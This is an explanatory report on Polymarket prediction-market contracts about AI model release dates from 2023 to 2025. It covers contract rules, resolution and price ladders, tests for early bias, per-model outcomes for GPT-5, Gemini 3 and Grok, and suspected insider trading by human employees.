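# Polymarket's markets on AI model release dates, 2023–2025, and whether they priced launches too early

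## How do release-date contracts work, and what would it mean for them to be too early?

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. It runs on Polygon, a public blockchain, and its users trade with a digital token worth one US dollar. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, put its trading volume during the 2024 US elections at more than $3.7 billion. Polymarket also lists contracts on when AI companies will release their next models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.0, xAI's Grok 4, and models from Anthropic and Meta.

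Many of the deadlines in these contracts passed without a launch between 2023 and 2025. Missed deadlines alone do not show whether traders expected models too soon, because a contract that trades at 10 cents on the dollar should fail nine times in ten.

### Shares, prices and settlement

Each contract has two kinds of share. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, a No share pays $1 if it does not, and the losing share pays nothing. A Yes price of 40 cents implies a probability of 40%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 55% expects to gain 15 cents a share, and their buying pushes the price up. Traders, not Polymarket, set the prices by posting offers in an order book. A new contract gets its first price when, for example, one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No. The exchange then converts their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share.

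The percentage Polymarket displays is only roughly the price at which anyone can trade. It is usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so a contract with buyers at 34 cents and sellers at 40 shows 37%. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the last trade instead, which may be old in a quiet market. The wait for settlement also affects prices. Someone who buys No at 97 cents in January and collects the dollar in December earns about 3% for the year, and may prefer to put the money elsewhere. A Yes share with almost no chance of paying out can therefore stay at 3 cents because nobody bets against it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, a 2026 study of this effect, notes more generally that the same raw price can correspond to different expected payoffs depending on how far off settlement is.

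Someone then has to declare which side won, which is called resolution. Polymarket leaves this to UMA, an outside blockchain protocol. Under Polymarket's published procedure, a proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to object by posting a matching bond. If no one objects, the proposal stands. A first challenge starts a new round, and a second sends the case to a vote by holders of UMA's token, in which case the whole process takes four to six days.

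Few cases go that far. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives a dispute rate of about 1.3%. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, anyone could still make a proposal. Since that September, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals on a given market to addresses with a record of accuracy, though anyone may still object. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) puts the number of these addresses at 177 by November. Saguillo and colleagues see the concentration of votes among large token holders as a weakness. They also cite the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which ended with two champions when the contract allowed for only one.

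### What counts as a release

Polymarket warns traders that a contract's title only describes the question and that "the rules define how it resolves". The contract on a GPT-5 release by July 31, 2025, whose text is preserved on the archive site Struct, is typical. It requires OpenAI to open the model to the general public by 11:59 PM Eastern Time that day. An open beta or a rolling waitlist that anyone may join counts, but a closed beta or "any form of private access" does not. OpenAI must also have announced that the model is open to the public, so a model that users found in a menu without an announcement would not count.

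A product's name matters as much as access to it. A product counts if it is called GPT-5 or is "recognized as a successor to GPT-4" in the way that GPT-4 followed GPT-3. Products labelled GPT-4.5, such as the one OpenAI released in February 2025, do not count. The rules give priority to official information from OpenAI, followed by "a consensus of credible reporting".

This wording does not specify who must recognise the successor if it has another name. It also does not mention price, so GPT-5 traders had to guess whether a model open only to subscribers paying $200 a month would count as available to the general public. Kalshi, a rival exchange, answered that question in advance for xAI's Grok 5. Its rule, which the comparison site ClearMarket reproduces, accepts a release limited to "a high-cost subscription tier".

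Staged rollouts can move the settling date by months. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, but the programmer Simon Willison, who live-blogged the presentation, recorded that outsiders could only apply to test it for safety. The public got o3 nearly four months later, on April 16, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, in between, but that would not have helped a Yes buyer, because the o3 contract on Struct excludes o3-mini and o3-pro by name and pays only on the full model.

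Some rules contain mistakes. The contract on Grok 4 by September 30, 2025 requires a public announcement "by Anthropic", although xAI makes Grok. Somebody evidently copied the text from another contract. Taken literally, the clause would have made a Yes almost impossible, but trades on Struct show that buyers still paid 99.9 cents for Yes. They were betting on the obvious intent, which Polymarket's procedure protects. Polymarket can issue clarifications after trading begins, but these may not change the question's fundamental meaning.

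The definition of "release" also varies between contracts. A late-2025 contract on whether OpenAI would release a new frontier model, also on Struct, excludes cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and versions tuned for a single task. Under the 2026 rules in Struct's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, both count, as does a GPT-5.7. Pooling contracts across years therefore mixes strict and loose definitions.

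### By-date contracts, exact dates and ladders

Polymarket used the same GPT-5 definitions for two types of contract. A by-date contract pays Yes if the release comes on or before the deadline. An exact-date contract pays Yes only if the release falls on the named day. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, so on Struct, Yes on a release by August 10 rose to 99.9 cents, while Yes on a release on August 8, just one day off, fell to a fraction of a cent.

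Exactly one of the exact-date outcomes wins, since a catch-all covers August 15 or later, so their Yes prices should add up to $1. A low price on any one date mostly reflects how narrow the target is. By-date contracts overlap, so several can pay out at once.

A set of by-date contracts on one release, with successive deadlines, forms a ladder. Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?* lists eight contracts on that one model, with $16.4 million in trading between them. To see how to read a ladder, take an invented one, with prices all from the same day in early March:

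- released by March 31: 30 cents
- released by April 30: 50 cents
- released by May 31: 80 cents

A launch in March satisfies all three contracts, so the chance of a launch in April is the difference between the first two prices, 20%. The chance for May is 30%, and the remaining 20% is the chance of a later launch or none at all. The April 30 contract trades at 50 cents, which makes that date the market's median forecast.

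A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. If the May 31 contract dropped to 45 cents while the April 30 contract stayed at 50, a trader could buy Yes on May and No on April for 95 cents in total. At least one of the two shares would pay $1 whatever happened, and both would pay if the model launched in May.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) uses such ladders to separate the chance that something happens at all from its timing if it does. Its example is a set of 63 deadlines for a US strike on Iran. One week before the strike, the February 28 contract stood at 0.20 and the December 31 contract at 0.75. Traders thus gave a strike a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if it did, a chance of 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, of happening by the end of February. In the invented ladder, the matching figure for March is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. A price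 that looks too high on an early deadline can come from a mistake about either the overall chance or the timing.

### Why the price should fall while nothing happens

A by-date contract loses value on every quiet day, because fewer days remain on which the model could appear. The simplest way to put numbers on this is to assume that an unreleased model has the same chance of release every day. The chance of getting through t more days without a launch is then e^(−λt), where λ is the daily rate, and the price of a Yes share should be

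P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If a contract trades at 50 cents with 30 days left, the price implies a constant release rate, λ, of about 0.023, or a 2.3% chance of release per day. If the model isn't released, the fair price falls to 37 cents with 20 days left, 21 cents with 10 days left, 15 cents with a week left and 2 cents on the last day.

The Yes share is still fairly priced at 50 cents. On the first day, there is a 2.3% chance that the model comes out and the share becomes worth $1, and a 97.7% chance that it doesn't and the price falls to 48.8 cents. The weighted average is 50 cents. The small chance of a large gain balances the more likely small losses, but a chart of any contract that ends in No will show mostly the losses.

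The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which uses the formula to look for insider trading in deadline markets, describes it as a "deliberately weak baseline" that needs only one fitted number and assumes no knowledge of timing within the window. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) similarly treats a price above the expected decay before the event as a possible sign of inside knowledge. But a constant rate can fit poorly. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) estimated separate rates for different kinds of event. Military and geopolitical events had a half-life of 2.9 days after the market opened. Regulatory decisions fell into two groups with such different timing that a single rate matched neither group.

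Model launches could easily violate the constant-rate assumption in the same way. Suppose a company has scheduled a product event for five days before the deadline, and traders see an even chance that the model appears there and almost no chance that it appears on any other day. The price should then stay near 50 cents for weeks and jump to $1 or collapse on the day of the event, whereas under the constant-rate assumption it should fall throughout. Sensible traders could produce either path, or a fall from 50 cents to 21 over twenty quiet days. The same fall would also appear if 50 cents had been far too high, so a declining price is no evidence of an earlier error.

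### Testing for early bias

Early bias means that by-date contracts trade above the rate at which they resolve Yes. A calibration check, which compares prices with outcomes, can detect this bias. If twenty contracts have an average price of 40 cents one month before their deadlines, about eight should resolve Yes. If only four did, that would point towards early bias, while eleven would point towards the market pricing launches too late.

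Testing whether markets priced launches too early requires prices from a fixed horizon, such as 30 days or 7 days before each deadline. A contract's final price is nearly always close to 0 or 100, so it can't show whether earlier prices were biased, and opening prices come from anywhere between a few days and many months before the deadline. Page and Clemen (2013) found that prediction-market prices are fairly accurate near expiry but less accurate further out, when contracts on unlikely events are overpriced and those on likely events are underpriced. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found a similar pattern on Polymarket.

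A contract's listed end date can differ from its actual deadline. Struct lists the July 31 GPT-5 contract as ending on June 30, so counting back 30 days from the listed date gives the price 61 days before the actual deadline. A launch can also settle a contract before the date chosen for measuring its price. A release on April 10 closes the May 31 contract three weeks before its 30-day mark, so a test of prices 30 days before the deadline covers only contracts on models that are still unreleased at that point.

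Ladders create a larger difficulty. The three invented prices add up to 1.6, the number of Yes results that the market expects from the ladder. What it gets depends entirely on one date:

| Launch | Implied chance | Contracts that resolve Yes | Expected minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 31 | 30% | 3 | −1.4 |
| In April | 20% | 2 | −0.4 |
| In May | 30% | 1 | +0.6 |
| Later or never | 20% | 0 | +1.6 |

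The ladder's prices look too early if the launch is on May 20 and too late if it is on April 10. If the prices are right, the last column averages zero over many releases, but a single release can't show that.

The outcomes of the contracts in a ladder are also correlated. For three unrelated contracts at 30, 50 and 80 cents, the variance of the number of Yes results would be 0.62. For the ladder it is 1.24, twice as much, so its three contracts provide about as much information as one and a half unrelated ones. The usual precautions don't fully correct for this. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* takes one price per market per day and clusters its statistics by market, which accounts for repeated prices of the same contract but still treats the April 30 and May 31 contracts as separate evidence.

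An analysis therefore has to group results by release. GPT-5's launch on August 7, for example, decided the contracts for both August 10 and August 31, after those for May 31, July 31 and August 5 had already failed. A model that slips collects failed contracts as Polymarket adds new deadlines, so a plain count of contracts gives the most weight to the most delayed models. A fairer method averages the gap between price and outcome within each release, then compares releases, counting each once. But this leaves a small sample. With a dozen releases, each with a ladder like the invented one, the average gap would have a standard error of about 11 cents, so a true bias of 5 cents would be indistinguishable from luck.

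## What did the contracts predict, and when did the models come out?

Archived Polymarket contracts are a good record of which AI models came out on time, but a poor record of what traders expected. The table lists 24 contracts on six models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The first three paid only if OpenAI announced GPT-5 in a particular quarter of 2024. The other 21 paid only if a model was released by a given date.

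The volumes are lifetime totals from Struct, except those for the 2024 contracts, which come from Accrue's *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?*, and the one for Grok 5, which comes from PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?*. The price columns give the Yes price in cents 30 and 7 days before the deadline. "Out" means the model had already come out by that day. Cells are blank where the value is unknown.

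| Contract | Volume | 30 days | 7 days | Result | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 announced, Q2 2024 | $82K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 announced, Q3 2024 | $354K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 announced, Q4 2024 | $572K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Mar 31, 2025 | $100K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Apr 30, 2025 | $26K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by May 31, 2025 | $42K | | about 0.4 | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
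| GPT-5 by Jun 30, 2025 | $435K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Jul 31, 2025 | $2M | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Aug 5, 2025 | $872K | | | No | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Aug 10, 2025 | $3M | | 75 (launch week) | Yes | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Aug 15, 2025 | $1M | | out | Yes | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-5 by Aug 31, 2025 | $1M | | out | Yes | Aug 7, 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 by Feb 28, 2025 | $176K | not open | | Yes | Feb 27, 2025 |
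| GPT-4.5 by Mar 31, 2025 | $71K | out | out | Yes | Feb 27, 2025 |
| New OpenAI model by Dec 13, 2025 | | | | Yes | Dec 11, 2025 (GPT-5.2) |
| Gemini 3 by Aug 31, 2025 | $200K | | | No | Nov 18, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 by Oct 15, 2025 | $879K | | | No | Nov 18, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 by Nov 15, 2025 | $5M | | | No | Nov 18, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 by Nov 22, 2025 | | | 69 (reported 5 days before) | Yes | Nov 18, 2025 |
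| Gemini 3 by Nov 30, 2025 | $6M | | out | Yes | Nov 18, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 by Dec 31, 2025 | | out | out | Yes | Nov 18, 2025 |
| Grok 4 by Sep 30, 2025 | | out | out | Yes | Jul 9, 2025 |
| Grok 4 by Dec 31, 2025 | $64K | out | out | Yes | Jul 9, 2025 |
| Grok 5 by Dec 31, 2025 | $109K | | | No | not in 2025 |

### GPT-5

Half the contracts in the table are about GPT-5. The three from 2024 had a different condition from the later ones. Under the rules in Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q3 2024?*, OpenAI had to announce officially that it had completed GPT-5, but the public did not need to have access. Interview remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not count. A fourth contract paid if no announcement came in 2024, and only one of the four could pay. The three failures are therefore one outcome, which traders had split by calendar quarter.

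At some point in 2024, traders may have thought an announcement that year likely. Among the traders Accrue lists for the fourth contract, one bought Yes, meaning no announcement that year, at 26 cents, and another at 49.9 cents. A price of 26 cents implies a 74% chance that OpenAI would announce GPT-5 before the year ended. Several other traders paid between 80 and 99 cents for the same share. The low prices fit the early months of the contract and the high ones the last weeks, when little time remained for an announcement. But the purchases are undated, so they don't show how long traders' high expectations lasted.

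Trading was thin in the spring of 2025. The April 30 contract drew $26,000 from 570 traders, with an average transaction of $17. The May 31 contract drew $42,000 from only 129 traders, according to Struct. A single determined buyer could have moved either price a long way. The July 31 contract drew about $2 million from 2,508 traders, with an average transaction of about $130. The contract for the last quarter of 2024 had already reached $572,000, so trading had not grown steadily.

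The trackers' totals are only roughly comparable. Orrery lists the May 31 contract's volume as $27,900, a third less than Struct's figure. Orrery and Accrue agree almost exactly on the 2024 contracts, so the table's 2024 figures may be lower than Struct's would be. If so, trading fell more in early 2025 than the table shows.

According to the same Orrery page, Yes on the May 31 contract fell by 0.4 percentage points over its last seven days and ended at about zero, so it must have cost about 0.4 cents a week before the deadline. Traders had all but ruled out a May launch by then, and GPT-5 came out 68 days after the deadline. The price of Yes in March or April, when a May launch was a more open question, is unknown.

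The later misses were much closer. GPT-5 came out 38 days after the June 30 deadline, seven days after July 31 and two days after August 5. Yes last traded at a fraction of a cent in these contracts, according to Struct's records, as it would in any contract about to resolve No.

The August 10 contract had the most trading of the nine, about $3 million. *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*, Digital Money Box's repost of an article from the crypto news site Brave New Coin, reported a price of 75 cents during launch week. Traders therefore thought a launch by that Sunday was likely but far from certain. OpenAI released the model on Thursday, August 7, and the contract paid out. The August 15 and August 31 contracts also paid out, with about $1 million in trading each.

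Traders also bet on the exact release day. By Struct's count, the contract for August 6 drew $245,000 and the one for August 8 drew $130,000. Both contracts lost because their dates were one day off.

A contract can have high volume without many people weighing up the date. In the August 15 contract, Struct records one trader selling 14,831 Yes shares at 99.9 cents, a sale worth about 1.5% of the contract's volume. One buyer took 11,027 of those shares for about $11,000 and stood to make $11. At that price, the outcome was no longer in real doubt. Trades like this one raise a contract's volume without showing when traders expected the model to come out.

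### GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, one day before the February 28 deadline, so the model met both that deadline and the March one. According to the contract text on Struct, Polymarket's contracts cite Altman's February 12 post that OpenAI planned to release the model in the coming weeks. Trading on the February 28 deadline therefore began at most 16 days before it, and there can be no price from 30 days out. The February contract drew $176,000 and the March one $71,000, more than the GPT-5 contracts for April and May combined.

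That launch also bears on whether an expensive subscription counts as public access. On the first day, OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, although developers could pay to use it through their own software. The February contract still traded at 99.9 cents for Yes. The GPT-5 contracts used the same wording on public access, so their traders had a precedent, though not a written rule.

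OpenAI's last major launch of 2025, GPT-5.2 on December 11, also came before a betting deadline. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, describes bets that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. Betting on OpenAI launches had grown by then. Drew elsewhere puts the bets on the company's latest model at nearly $10 million in one week, compared with about $8.5 million in total for the nine by-date contracts on GPT-5. Drew's figure may include bets on exchanges other than Polymarket.

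OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a different release pattern. The company presented o3 and o3-mini together in December 2024, but released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, and o3 on April 16, alongside a newer small model, o4-mini. A trader who inferred from the joint presentation that o3 would launch with o3-mini would have been more than two months early on o3. No dated prices survive to show whether traders made that mistake.

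### Gemini 3

Gemini 3 markets drew far more money than those on GPT-5. The eight contracts on whether it would be released by a given date drew $16.4 million, according to Accrue, and 18 contracts on the exact day drew another $13.5 million. Google released the model on November 18, 2025. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it reached Google Search on the first day, which left little room to dispute that the public had access. The contracts referred to "Gemini 3.0", a name Google did not use, but their rules also accepted a recognised successor to Gemini 2.0.

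Interest rose with each deadline. The August 31 contract drew $200,000 from 444 traders, and the October 15 contract drew $879,000 from 1,740. The November 15 contract drew about $5 million from 3,810 traders by Struct's count, the most traders for any contract in the table. The model launched 79 days after the first of these deadlines, 34 days after the second and 3 days after the third.

The November 30 contract was larger still, at about $6 million, and paid out with 12 days left. The December 31 contract also paid out. Judging by the last daily change in Orrery's *The market moved*, it stood at 98.6 cents a day before its final price. For the intermediate deadline of November 22, the press article *Google Gemini 3 Dropping This Month?* (Malik, 2025) reported an implied probability of 69% on November 17, the day before the launch.

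Struct gives the same end date, October 31, for the August, October and November contracts, so that date can mislead, as it can with the July 31 contract on GPT-5.

The exact-day contracts allow a closer look at what traders expected just before the launch. Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?* records each contract's last price and how far it had moved in 24 hours. The November 18 contract ended at 100 cents after a rise of 35.4, so it had stood at 64.6 cents a day earlier. The same subtraction gives the prices for the remaining days:

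| Launch date | Price about a day before |
|---|---|
| November 18 | 65 cents |
| November 19 | 16 cents |
| November 20 | 8 cents |
| November 21 or 22 | 3 cents |
| November 23 to 29 | 5 cents |
| November 30 or later | 6 cents |

The prices add up to $1.03, close enough to the expected $1 to suggest that they date from about the same time. At that time, traders gave Google roughly a 65% chance of launching on the day it did and about a 90% chance of launching by November 22. The 69% in Malik's article must be from earlier, before the price rose considerably.

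This forecast was accurate, but it was made only one day ahead. The November 18 contract drew $9.3 million, more than two-thirds of the money in the exact-day set, and some of that trading may have happened after Google released the model. None of this shows what traders expected in September, when the October 15 deadline was still a month away.

### Grok, Claude and Llama

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025 and Grok 4 on July 9. Grok 4 beat its September 30 deadline by nearly three months and its December 31 deadline by nearly six. Few people bet on it: the December contract drew $64,000 from 108 traders, according to Struct.

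Between those two launches, xAI skipped Grok 3.5, although Musk had said that subscribers would get an early version in May 2025. The Grok 4 contracts excluded anything labelled Grok 3.5, so releasing it would not have helped Yes buyers.

Grok 5 did not come out in 2025, and its December 31 contract resolved No. PolymarketScan's page shows Yes at 0.2 cents shortly before the end and about $109,000 in trading on the contract. The trackers' totals differ here too. PolymarketScan lists $216,609 across two Grok 5 contracts, while Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?* lists $160,000 across three, although the two sites may have taken their figures at different times. The Grok 5 rules repeat the error in the Grok 4 rules by requiring an announcement from Anthropic.

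In June 2024, Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its Claude 3.5 family, later that year, but it never did. Its next Opus model came out on May 22, 2025, as part of Claude 4.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for download on April 5, 2025, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. It had still not released Behemoth by September 2, according to Mantic's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* (2025), a background page for a forecasting question. A contract on the release of "Llama 4" by the end of April would therefore have resolved Yes, while one on Behemoth by the end of August would have resolved No.

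No archived Polymarket contract is known for Grok 3.5, Claude 3.5 Opus or Llama 4. If Polymarket never listed contracts for the first two, a count of failed contracts leaves out two clear cases in which a company named a release date and then did not release the model.

### How many deadlines passed, and how many prices are missing

Ten of the 21 by-date contracts expired without a release, and the other eleven resolved Yes. Six of the ten failures were on GPT-5, three on Gemini 3 and one on Grok 5. Every listed contract on GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 resolved Yes. Weighting each model equally lowers the failure rate from 48% to 36%. Among contracts with available volumes, the failed ones drew about $10 million and the successful ones about $11 million. A fuller archive would change all these figures, since Gemini 3 alone had at least two more by-date contracts than are listed here.

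It is much harder to count how many releases beat the market's median date, because only two models have prices that allow even a rough estimate. A day before Gemini 3 launched, the median was November 18, the actual release date. In GPT-5's launch week, the median was no later than August 10. The model came out on August 7, but one price isn't enough to tell whether that was slightly before or slightly after the median. GPT-5 had also missed a much earlier median, if the 26-cent purchase in 2024 reflected the market at the time. Traders then thought an announcement was most likely before the end of that year, but the model came out more than seven months after the year ended. There is no basis for an estimate for GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 or Grok 5.

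The table has 48 cells for prices, two for each contract. Twelve could not hold a useful price because the model was already out or trading had not begun. Of the other 36, 33 are blank. The remaining three prices are all from the last week or so before a deadline, with none from 30 days out.

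## What moved the prices?

Most of the evidence on price moves comes from news stories published while the contracts were trading. Reporters tended to write about a market when a launch looked close and the price was rising, so there are fewer figures for quiet months and failed rumours. The table gives Yes prices in cents before and after each piece of news, with blanks where the price is unknown.

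| News | Contract | Before | After | Launch | Right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's post, Feb 12, 2025 | GPT-4.5 by Feb 28 | not open | | Feb 27 | Yes |
| Podcast, posts and leaks, by early Aug 2025 | GPT-5 by Aug 10 | | 75 | Aug 7 | Yes |
| Musk's year-end date, Aug 2025 | Grok 5 by Dec 31 | | | not in 2025 | No |
| Leaked schedule, Oct 11, 2025 | Gemini 3, late October | | | Nov 18 | No |
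| Pichai's emojis, by Nov 17, 2025 | Gemini 3 by Nov 22 | 69 | about 90 | Nov 18 | Yes |
| Suspected insider bets, by Nov 28, 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash by Dec 15 | | 9 | Dec 17 | Yes |
| Suspected insider bets, Dec 2025 | New OpenAI model by Dec 13 | | | Dec 11 | Yes |
| Software leak, Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 by Apr 23 | 64 | 93 | Apr 23 | Yes |

Only two rows have a price on both sides of the news, and one of those is from 2026.

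### Executives' posts

Polymarket wrote the GPT-4.5 contracts in response to Altman's post about the model, so there is no earlier price to compare. The post also shaped the rules. According to Struct, the February contract would have resolved No if OpenAI had released GPT-5 first. Altman had promised GPT-4.5 within weeks, which could have meant February or March. The February contract resolved Yes.

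Musk's dates were less reliable. xAI never released the Grok 3.5 he had promised for May 2025. In late June he said Grok 4 would come just after July 4, and it came on July 9. Traders had therefore seen him miss one recent date and keep another when he said in August that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year. Grok 5 did not come out by then.

It is unclear whether traders discounted the third. Powerdrill's *Grok 5 released by?*, a blog post promoting the company's forecasting software, dismissed traders' hopes for a 2025 launch as "pure hopium" and put the chance at 20%, but it gave no market price for comparison. If the contract was trading at 15 cents, for example, traders were already more sceptical than Powerdrill.

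Prices from just before and just after Musk's August statement would help show whether traders discounted it. An executive's promise should move the price more when the executive is much more likely to make it if the model is on schedule than if it isn't. Suppose a contract stands at 30 cents, and Musk would promise a year-end launch 90% of the time if xAI were on schedule and 60% of the time if it weren't. His promise should then raise the price to only 39 cents. If another executive would make the same promise 90% of the time when on schedule but only 10% of the time otherwise, it should raise the price to 79 cents. A small reaction to Musk's statement would therefore suggest that traders discounted it, though it could also mean that they had expected it.

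When someone on X posted Polymarket's 69% chance that Gemini 3 would come out by November 22, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied with two "thinking" emojis but gave no date. About a day before the launch, the exact-day contracts implied a roughly 90% chance of release by the same deadline. The emojis may have contributed to that rise, but buyers also had much better evidence. Malik noted that users had begun spotting the model in Google's Canvas tool and in some versions of its mobile app.

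### Leaks and press reports

In the week OpenAI released GPT-5, the price of a bet on a launch by Sunday, August 10 reached 75 cents. An article on Digital Money Box attributed the rise to Sam Altman's appearance on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, his comments on X and leaks to the press. It also mentioned speculation that insiders were behind large purchases from new accounts. Each of these would have pushed the price up, but their separate effects can't be measured without earlier prices.

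The news pointed to the right week, and a buyer at 75 cents made a one-third profit within days. But traders still holding Yes on the August 5 contract at its deadline lost, because the launch came two days later. That contract had 880 traders, by Struct's count.

Two months later, rumours about Gemini 3's launch date were wrong. The first gave October 9, but the product Google announced that day was Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI tools for businesses. On October 11, an X user posted a picture of what appeared to be an internal schedule. BGR's *Leak Says Google Might Release The Gemini 3.0 Model On October 22* (2025) reported that the same user later claimed to have verified that an announcement would come before the end of the month.

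The schedule listed an October 22 announcement meant to coincide with the "Gemini 3.0 launch moment". In Android Authority's *The next version of Google Gemini could be just around the corner* (2025), Mishaal Rahman, the site's editor-at-large, judged that the document could be genuine. Four days after publication, the site added that a news outlet called Sources had reported that Google would wait until December, as it had with the two previous generations. Google released the model on November 18, which was 27 days after the leaked date and about two weeks before December.

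The schedule may have been fake, or Google may have changed a real plan. If Google changed the plan, even an employee who had read the original could have lost money betting on it.

This false alarm is a good candidate for a case where traders priced a launch too early, but no dated prices yet show how they reacted. If they believed the leak, contracts with deadlines at the end of October or later should have risen, while the October 15 contract should have fallen, because the leaked date of October 22 was a week after its deadline.

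The effect of a leak is easier to see in a later case. In April 2026, traces of GPT-5.5 appeared in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reported that the chance of a release by April 23 had risen from 64% to 93% in a week, and the chance of one by April 30 from 89% to 98.9%. The implied chance of a launch from April 24 to 30 therefore fell from 25% to about 6%. About 19 of the 29 points that the April 23 contract gained came from traders moving their forecasts forward by a few days. The other ten came from the chance they had given to a launch after April or none at all.

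OpenAI released the model on April 23, according to Miller's follow-up, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release Sets New Market Expectations*. The 93% price was from launch day, so other signs during the week may explain part of the rise.

### Trades that may have used inside information

Drew reported in The Information that four of the Polymarket accounts that had bet OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025 made more than $13,000 between them when GPT-5.2 came out. The timing raised suspicions that the account holders worked at OpenAI or knew someone who did.

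In *Prediction markets*, Kubinec (2025) doubted that an insider was trading. He asked why anyone with access to one of the world's most valuable private companies would risk losing that access for a few thousand dollars. The objection is reasonable in this case, but some employees do take the risk. In early 2026, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the company had fired someone for using confidential information on prediction markets. Wired broke the story, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes it at length. OpenAI did not reveal the person's name or trades, so the dismissal can't be tied to any contract on a model's release.

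Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of betting on OpenAI since March 2023. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, the blockchain accounts from which people trade, as suspected insider trades. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and others concerned Altman's job. Two days after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from it again.

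The largest cluster appeared in the 40 hours before the browser launch in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, chief executive of Unusual Whales, called the clustering "the tell". The public already expected a browser that year, and the Digital Money Box article had put the chance at 74% in early August. That expectation doesn't explain why so many new wallets arrived in the last two days.

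Unusual Whales looked at the age of an account, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other factors. An insider has good reason to use a new account and bet heavily on one thing, but a newcomer who has just read about a leak might do the same. The August 10 contract on GPT-5 had 1,481 traders, according to Struct. If one in twenty had been a newcomer making a single large bet on Yes, about 74 wallets would have fitted the pattern when the model came out, even if none of their owners had inside information. One person can also control several wallets, so 13 wallets need not mean 13 insiders. The published account of the analysis doesn't compare these winners with new wallets that made equally large bets and lost, which would be a fairer test.

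A more serious case involves Google. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that a trader called AlphaRaccoon had made more than $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Gemini 3. The November 18 contract was priced at 65 cents about a day before the launch. At that price, a profit that size would have required buying around 430,000 shares for about $280,000. The trader then made far more betting on Google's annual search rankings.

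At the time, nothing public connected the AlphaRaccoon account to Google. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering, alleging that he was AlphaRaccoon and had made about $1.2 million from confidential information. The office's announcement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, covers trades from October 15 to December 4, 2025, a period that includes the Gemini 3 launch. But it does not mention bets on Gemini, and the charges are allegations.

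Like most contracts in known insider cases, contracts on model releases depend on whether an event happens by a set date. An earlier study cited in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* found that 87.5% of documented cases involved these by-date contracts. The inventory covers only 32 markets from eight episodes, and its two largest groups concern US conflicts with Iran and Venezuela. The figure also doesn't show how many by-date contracts attract insiders, and that number may be very small.

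The same paper tries to measure leakage from prices alone. For a contract that resolves Yes, its score is the share of the total rise that took place before the event became public:

score = (price just before the event − opening price) / (1 − opening price)

A contract that opened at 40 cents and stood at 75 a minute before the launch would score 35/60, or 0.58. For GPT-5, such a score would mix the effects of insiders' trades with those of a public podcast and press leaks. The method also produced a usable score for only one of the 32 markets in the known cases. That score was 0.012, which means almost none of the rise came early.

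### Whether insiders help the market

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". On this view, an employee who buys Yes at 50 cents and pushes the price to 90 reveals that a launch is near, which helps people who want a forecast but don't bet.

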